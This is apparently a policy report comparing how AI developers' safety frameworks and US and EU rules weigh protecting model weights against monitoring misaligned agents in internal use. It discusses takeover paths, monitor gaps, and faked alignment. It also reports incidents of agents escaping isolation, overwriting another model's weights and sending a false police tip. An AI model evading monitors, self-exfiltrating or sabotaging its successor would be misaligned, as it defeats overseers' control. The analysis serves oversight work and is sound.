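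ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use, which the previous version had hardly covered, but called the framework underspecified and totally inadequate for that risk. The blog's main complaint was that the framework rarely says how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. RAND's levels at least name the attacker that the defences should stop, and some of them limit outgoing data to a fixed amount. Without something comparable for monitoring, OpenAI could meet its duty with a monitor that catches half of all misbehaviour or one that catches nearly all of it.

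On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its upcoming model Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds.

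In the meantime OpenAI adopted more exact rules for its own research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August it also required monitoring for every other use of Astra with tools. It applied the strictest isolation to Astra and other work related to hacking.

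These rules apply long before release, and staff can easily tell whether a model falls under them, but the stricter ones depend on cyber ability. An AI could be a mediocre hacker but a very good researcher, which would make it better placed to influence its successor than to break out. Monitoring of everything above Sol's level would still cover it, but a threshold based on hacking would not show that it needed closer attention.

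In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal purposes. It lists loss of control as a risk category alongside cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation, and deals with security separately. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, also tied safeguards to capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined "AI Safety Levels", and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced this arrangement in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is built around a safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and external reviews. One appendix sets out commitments that depend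 on what competitors do.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the threshold most relevant to the two paths as the point at which Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have security that could stop the best-resourced hackers in the world, including governments, from stealing its models. It also plans to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development.

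A single threshold therefore calls for both weight security and internal control. Anthropic doesn't have to decide which path is likelier, because both sets of safeguards are due at the same time. The rule also covers models the company never releases, since they can speed up research as much as released ones. However, Anthropic only plans to have these safeguards in place by then and doesn't promise to stop if they aren't. Both are also large projects that need the same security engineers, so if one falls behind, Anthropic will still have to decide which to put first.

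Some of the monitoring already exists. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that a monitor checks every action by the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before the agent can carry it out. In August this monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to people.

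This is stronger than review after the fact, at least for agents on that platform. But the block rate doesn't show how many harmful actions got through, and it could be low because agents behave well or because the monitor misses a lot. Anthropic also estimated that in one week of July about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work. It called the estimate conservative and noted that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

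### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

Anthropic has argued since February 2026 that the risk from automated research is at most low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. METR published the review in May and expected at the time that Anthropic would revise the public version of the report.

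The August report again rated the risk low. According to rud.is, it did so with noticeably less confidence, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. Once a model passes nearly every task, a test can't show how far the model is from a threshold. Anthropic therefore has to rely more on the speed of progress, which it can measure only after the progress has happened.

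In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning. Crossing it means the stronger safeguards are due, but a company can be late with them for some time before a catastrophe happens.

Anthropic held in August that its models had not reached the threshold of 2, although METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, given how uncertain METR's own estimates were, so whether the rule applied depended on how Anthropic handled its uncertainty. A more cautious rule would require the safeguards once the plausible range includes the threshold, not once the best estimate has passed it.

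Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on the exact wording. Rodriguez's version requires AI to cause the research speedup. If AI alone has to account for the doubling, METR's best guesses put Anthropic at about 1.7 in October, below the threshold, but if the overall pace counts, Anthropic had reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read METR's findings together with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

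Accounts of what Anthropic then told investors differ in emphasis. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that the company expected it might soon reach the threshold, but was still evaluating the data and had not found any current model to be past it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says in its latest filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace of progress and what it expects from its next models. This agrees with the declaration of 10 November. The two accounts may describe different versions of the filing, or Anthropic may consider its overall situation past the threshold without saying so of any single model.

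Anthropic had not said what it would do about this, only that it was evaluating the implications. It had also told investors that it didn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and create new leading models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

The delay is the most worrying part. If the policy works as intended, the security and monitoring should be ready by the time a model crosses the threshold, so the company has to predict when that will happen and start early. If models improve twice as fast as before, they advance as much during a six-month security project as they used to in a year.

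### OpenAI's account of how the weighting changes

OpenAI's account of 18 November 2026 comes closer to an explicit weighting than either framework does. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Safeguards that carry more weight |
|---|---|---|
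| Research | Isolated environments with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack, company code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever people and organisations connect it to | Alignment and system-level controls |

OpenAI reasons that it knows least about a model's alignment while it is still training it, so during that stage it limits what the model could do if it turned out to be misaligned. Agents run with few privileges in isolated environments on virtual machines, and a further barrier cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. As evidence of good behaviour accumulates, the company gives the model more access and relies more on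 that evidence.

According to IT Home, a Chinese technology site, once employees start using a model for practical work, OpenAI monitors mainly for attempts to bypass security restrictions and for sensitive data being sent where it shouldn't go. The post also introduces a "Control Room", which can stop a research job from producing further model output within 35 seconds of an order. This control is built into the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch.

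At an egress limit of 10 MB/s, only 350 MB could leave in 35 seconds, less than a thousandth of a 1 TB weight file. Noticing the problem and deciding to act now take much longer than stopping the model. The switch stops only the model's output, so a program that an agent has already started might keep copying files unless something else stops it.

OpenAI's order of safeguards makes sense for an escape-first AI, which has the most to gain from acting before people have examined it, when isolation is strictest. An improve-first AI has a reason to behave well in training, pass the review and wait for internal deployment. It would then have access to the company's code and research under looser isolation, while OpenAI relied more heavily on alignment the AI had faked. Monitoring of all internal use with tools is the main remaining safeguard that doesn't assume the review was right.

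The alternative, keeping every model as isolated in internal use as in training, would prevent most of the work the model is there to do, and OpenAI's existing requirements already slow its releases. A compromise is to relax isolation task by task. For example, an agent fixing a website doesn't need access to the next model's training data, and one preparing training data usually doesn't need Slack.

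### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and such arguments have long been used in aviation and nuclear power. Companies use capability thresholds to decide when they need more protection, and a safety case has to show that the protection is enough. OpenAI now uses safety cases, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September OpenAI still called them an "aspirational north star". The company doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected complexity.

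OpenAI's guidelines from that month cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They call for people to help check training data and for records of agents' work that nobody can edit afterwards. They also call for developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set limits beyond which training cannot proceed. Tracking test recognition bears directly on the improve-first path, because a model that can tell tests from real work can behave well during tests and misbehave otherwise.

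Outside assessors will examine parts of the argument. thezvi lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

All four claims concern what a model does inside the company, and none concerns people stealing its weights. The strength of a safety case also depends on how its claims combine. If the case needs all four, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 66 percent. If two safeguards back each other up, and each independently fails 10 percent of the time, both fail only 1 percent of the time. A safety case should therefore state which claims must all hold and which back each other up.

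The claims are also less independent if the model is scheming, because it would behave well in tests and in internal use for the same reason. Good results on the second and third claims may then amount to one piece of evidence. The fourth claim is probably the most important, because the others are much harder to trust without it.

Former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions for the assessors unacceptable. thezvi complains that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees, while the agreements give each assessor only the access its evaluation needs. An assessor who can't choose what to look at may confirm a safety case without finding what the company left out of it. Apollo will at least publish its limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess.

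### What the thresholds follow

Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. It also extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. It was more tentative about misalignment, for which it suggested automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

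Meta's framework of February 2025 had thresholds only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not release a model that reached the high threshold and would stop developing one that reached the critical threshold. In its framework of August 2025, xAI promised security good enough to keep out motivated thieves without state backing. For loss of control, xAI relied largely on a test of honesty, which a model could pass while lying in nearly half the cases. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. The 2025 texts therefore show how the three companies started out and may not be their current rules.

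| Company and version | What triggers weight security | What triggers internal control | How exact | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Two years' progress in one | The same threshold | Numerical threshold, broader safeguards | By the time of the crossing, with or without a release |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | High in any category | High in cybersecurity | Described abilities, no required success rate | High before deployment, Critical during development |
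| OpenAI, August 2026 rules | Not part of these rules | Sol's level for monitoring, Astra for the strictest isolation | Named models and types of work | During training and testing |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, or with AI research | Ability to undermine human control | Security levels for weights, tentative for control | Before release, and before some internal use |
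| Meta, 2025 | Cyberattacks and weapons | No threshold for misalignment | Described outcomes | Before release, or during development if critical |
| xAI, 2025 | Applies at all times | A test of honesty | A numerical score | Mainly before release |

The weight security in these documents is mainly a response to theft and misuse by people, so it would look much the same whichever path a misaligned AI was likelier to take. If everyone were certain that AIs never scheme, most of the weight security in the table would still make sense, because foreign governments and criminals would still want the models. Most of the internal control would lose its purpose, although some of it would still catch misuse by employees and accidents caused by agents.

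Google DeepMind's highest security level supports this reading. It called for the strongest protection against theft once a model could automate AI research. That is when an improve-first takeover becomes most plausible and when weight security does least to prevent one. The requirement is still sensible, because such a model would be the most valuable thing a rival could steal.

Companies have adopted internal control more in response to incidents than because of any theory. Within about four months of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all internal use with tools. Anthropic's threshold is the main exception, because it ties internal monitoring directly to AI research, but it covers both theft and monitoring without ranking them.

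### The criticism that internal safeguards lag

Critics object that frameworks were developed around a model's release, while the danger starts earlier. Speaking to Transformer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the July attack to a new plane crashing during a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers. Employees may work with versions of a model that lack the public version's safeguards. Even if the model is honest, someone with bad intentions could use such a version to steal the weights or carry out an attack.

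Anthropic gave an example in its August report. Since May 2025, it had released models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors until April 2026, and 133 million chats took place without them. Apparently nobody had decided to exempt contractors, since rud.is describes the gap as one that Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier. These filters guard against misuse by people, but a monitor for misaligned agents could be missing from part of a company for eleven months in the same way.

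The companies don't really deny that their safeguards lagged. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their abilities, and that its standards must stay ahead of them. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. IT Home reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. OpenAI says the new measures are part of a wider tightening, not only a response to the attack. According to Help Net Security, the measures added significant costs and delays to its research.

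Pausing is a strong response because it is expensive and hard to fake. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had already got out, and a pause of two weeks or 11 days helps only if the company can fix the problem in that time. Anthropic's response relies more on disclosure. As thezvi notes, its report ran to 186 pages and included failures it did not have to reveal. Disclosure lets outsiders see how late a safeguard was, but the company still decides what to do next.

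## How laws and policy proposals weight the two

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, but governments can make its promises harder to withdraw. Governments can require a company to adopt a safeguard, report on it, or let outsiders check it. These requirements differ a lot in what they achieve. For example, a company that only has to report on its monitoring could comply by truthfully reporting that it does very little.

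### The European code

The most specific requirements are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign the Code can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

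*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites a clause that requires signatories to guard against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". The clause covers both paths, since self-exfiltration begins an escape-first takeover and sabotage of AI development can begin an improve-first one. It also counts an AI as an insider, whereas Pistillo and colleagues found that most US government policies define an insider as a person.

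ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists four measures the Code requires against insiders. Companies must check the backgrounds of people who could reach unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, sandbox models to make self-exfiltration less likely, and check training data for signs of tampering. The last is the most relevant to the improve-first path, but it may not go far enough, because an agent whose job is to write training data doesn't need to tamper with anything for the company to use what it writes.

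Delaney and colleagues explain that the Code also covers models that a company uses only internally, and that the ability to automate AI research is one of the sources of risk signatories must assess. Signatories also have to tell the European AI Office how a model helps to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so the Office could learn, for example, that one model had graded its successor's safety tests. It is less clear whether the AI Act itself covers internal use, so a developer that hasn't signed the Code might argue that it doesn't have to report this to the Office.

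### California and New York

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), relies more on disclosure. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, so a model can fall under the law long before its release.

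Large developers must publish a safety framework, which according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The requirement on modification would cover Sable's replacement of another model's weights with its own. Delaney and colleagues add that the section on internal use must cover models that get around oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially identical text.

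The two laws treat weight security and internal control equally, but neither sets a minimum standard for either. A developer has to describe its safeguards and then implement them as described, so a company at SL2 could comply by promising only SL2. A company that promises more has more ways to break the law, which may encourage companies to promise less.

California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A three-month schedule may be too slow. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. If reports are due on fixed dates 91 days apart, the chance that one is due in a given 42-day period is about 46 percent (42 / 91). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, long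 enough for about two reports. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would fix the problem.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state might therefore hear about a scheming model sooner than about a stolen one. This suits the improve-first path, where an early warning is most useful, but it seems a mistake to wait for injuries after a theft, because the copy may have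 been running elsewhere for months by then.

### Ten practices for control incidents

On 16 October 2026, after the summer's incidents, three US agencies issued voluntary guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions. They were NIST, which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term wherever the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

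NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits or security measures their operator has set. Its ten practices follow the stages of such an incident. The examples in the last column draw partly on a lawyers' summary in National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

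| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Give agents only the access their task needs |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Keep agents away from monitoring systems and logs |
| Respond | 5. Keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Pause similar agents automatically |
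| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see if the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Working with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | Tell organisations whose systems an agent broke into |

The first practice mentions both weights and internal use. Under it, developers should find and restrict unauthorised ways for agents to persist or communicate, especially channels for copying weights or running a model unmonitored. An unmonitored copy could serve either an escape-first or an improve-first takeover, and the agencies don't rank it above or below a copy of the weights. But nearly everything else in the document concerns what agents do and how to stop them, so it leans heavily towards internal control. A spy stealing the weights would not count as a control incident, because no agent would have acted without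 instructions.

The definition has a gap on the improve-first path. The agencies treat the actions of an intentionally backdoored model (one secretly built to misbehave in certain situations) as instructed, so those actions don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. If a misaligned AI planted a hidden loyalty in its successor, the planting would be a control incident. But if nobody noticed until the successor acted on that loyalty, the company might file the case as an ordinary cyberattack. The guidance doesn't settle whether an earlier AI counts as the "adversarial source" of an instruction.

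Two recommended practices would have helped in July. One, listed by National Law Review, is to have humans, and models from outside the family under suspicion, check the key facts of an incident. METR and Redwood's researchers instead had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which Sol had taken part. The other is to start a training run, test or deployment only once senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. This makes somebody clearly responsible for restricting an AI, a role that Carlucci and colleagues could not find in the companies' public documents.

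The agencies ask companies to preserve a model's weights and earlier saved versions because investigators need them to work out what went wrong. This practice could also conflict with weight security, since each preserved version is another file a thief could steal. A company should probably store them offline, where agents can't reach them, since investigators rarely need them.

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. CISA specifically mentioned unreleased agents with reduced safeguards in a statement quoted by The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy agents. This weaker wording would have to cover an agent that helps with AI research every day, which is work that gives an improve-first AI many of its opportunities.

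In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga complains that the NIST document neglects the organisations that agents attack. By his account, four AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. He has an interest here, since he sells security services to potential victims. But one of his examples shows that any reporting rule depends on good monitoring, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and it went undetected for 72 days.

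The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. If they do, a company that ignored the advice on copying weights could find it hard to defend its conduct after a theft.

### What the White House accord adds

The White House accord of 29 September adds a promise of outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it.

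The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the accord's four layers of control. Companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure the models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a board committee receives the results. None of the layers mentions protecting weights from theft.

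The accord therefore favours internal control more than the other texts considered here, but its demands are vague. Auditors assess whether controls operate "as intended" by the company, so a company that intends to monitor 75 percent of its agents' activity, and does so, could pass. Business Standard points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

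| Text | Force | Weights | Internal use | Reports | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Binds signatories | Protect them, including from the model itself | Assess risks, sandbox models, check training data | To the AI Office | Security assurance requirements |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Law | Describe protection and keep to it | Describe risk management and keep to it | Public framework, regular summaries to the state | Describe any use of third parties |
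| Ten practices | Voluntary | Restrict channels for copying | Limit access, monitor, shut down | Voluntary reports to NIST and NSA | Work with independent auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not mentioned | Monitor capabilities and alignment, prevent hacking | To a board committee | Independent auditor or evaluator |

### Two proposals with different starting points

Unlike the two state laws and the ten practices, a proposal by Clymer and colleagues specifies which safeguard should come first. It grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts and sets out two thresholds of AI ability, with the safeguards a developer should have before reaching each.

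Developers reach the first threshold when AI agents automate most internal research and engineering. The test is whether a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, the company should understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, and should be able to detect agents that badly misuse compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. Both measures have to work even if the agents try to undermine them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

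The proposal calls for protecting weights against AIs and the best-resourced human attackers only at the second threshold, when AI agents could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help. It sets the requirement there because a leaked model is far more dangerous if it can keep improving. The proposal therefore assumes that the dangers of improve-first takeover arise first, and that escape becomes critical later, if at all.

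A company may have to start work on weight security before internal control, even though the deadline for internal control comes first, because weight security takes longer. Clymer and colleagues expect defences against the most capable attackers to need years of concerted effort. They describe their thresholds as non-binding tools for communication.

Some companies may have passed the first threshold already. Thomas Kwa estimated that coding agents more than double the output of Anthropic's researchers. If so, the company would lose more than half its output by giving up the agents, but probably half or less by laying off half the staff. Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute his figure, but on his estimate the tools for detecting compute misuse should be in place now.

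*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, treats the problem as one of national security. It places weight security under non-proliferation, alongside controls on AI chips, and compares both to keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Its discussion of weight theft is mostly about human thieves. It discusses an intelligence explosion separately, as something a rival state might start. That state could come to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of its AI and cause a global catastrophe.

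They propose to meet that second danger with deterrence. States would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to a runaway gain in capability, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. This is meant to prevent an improve-first takeover in another country, where the threatened government can't monitor the agents itself.

Deterrence of this kind works only if governments can tell how far their rivals have got. A state can see a large data centre by satellite, but not whether the AI inside is serving customers or designing its successor. Spies might find out, but good security is meant to stop them. A company that reached SL5 would be much safer from theft, but a nervous rival might then assume the worst about its research and attack too early. Governments that wanted both strong security and deterrence would need an agreed way to inspect each other's projects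 without exposing the weights to theft.

Clymer and colleagues propose that companies tell their own governments about serious internal risks, and that those governments have legal powers to step in quickly. This seems a better way to handle an AI misbehaving in a domestic company, since the government can act without damaging a data centre or provoking a war, but it doesn't help against a project abroad.

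### What outsiders can check

When Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the US and British AI institutes tested models only before public release and could not track what companies used internally. The European and Californian reports now give governments some information, though mostly in the companies' own words. The accord's auditors report to a company's board, so their findings need not reach a government.

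Physical weight security is the easiest safeguard for an outsider to check. An inspector can confirm that a machine has no outside connection, measure the capacity of a cable and try to send out a harmless file the size of the weights. These tests don't require access to research secrets, and the results stay valid until somebody changes the equipment. Software barriers are harder to check because the company may alter them the day after the visit. No inspection can prove that nobody has already stolen a copy of the weights.

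An inspector may need only a small sample of records of agents' work to check internal control. Suppose a company claims to monitor all its agents but misses 10 percent of their machine time. An inspector who picks 50 moments of machine time at random and asks for the monitoring record of each has a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of finding a gap. If the company misses only 1 percent, the chance falls to 39 percent, and the inspector would need about 300 samples to raise it to 95 percent. The sample has to come from the hardware's own records, because a hidden copy of an agent won't appear in the company's list of known sessions.

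Checking that someone monitors the agents is easier than checking that the monitors recognise misbehaviour. An inspector can show them old incidents or plant new examples, but this tests only the kinds of misbehaviour that people have thought of. Such tests also expose much more of the company's work than checking that monitoring takes place, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how reluctant a company can be to publish such details. As a partial solution, Delaney and colleagues suggest publishing a summary of the evidence on AI misbehaviour and sending details about human insiders to regulators in confidence. Regulators could also receive the most sensitive monitoring records in confidence.

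None of these texts requires full compute accounting. The ten practices come close with their warning about models running unmonitored. The proposal by Clymer and colleagues comes closer, because developers would have to be able to confirm that agents aren't using large amounts of compute in unintended ways. But a company could meet that standard with alarms for suspicious jobs, without adding up its total compute use. The key indicators that Delaney and colleagues recommend for risk reports cover permissions, monitoring and security tests, but not unexplained compute.

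Outsiders could check part of such an account without the company's help. Purchase records, or the chip tracking that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, would show how many accelerators a company has, and 25,000 secretly busy ones would be hard to miss on an electricity meter. Smaller uses are harder to detect. If a busy accelerator draws 700 watts and an idle one 100, an AI that secretly used 1,000 accelerators the company had recorded as idle would raise consumption by 0.6 megawatts. In a data centre that draws about 70 megawatts, that is less than 1 percent of the total and easily lost among changes in cooling and normal work. If the AI instead took computing time from declared jobs, the meter would not reveal it.

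For anything smaller than Greenblatt's worst case, an inspector would therefore also need the company's job records. NIST may make those records easier to compare. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to examine how logging should change for AI systems and what evidence investigators need. In the meantime, a government could ask each developer what percentage of its compute it can't explain. That figure would fit naturally in California's regular summaries on internal use, and it would reveal little about how the company trains its models.
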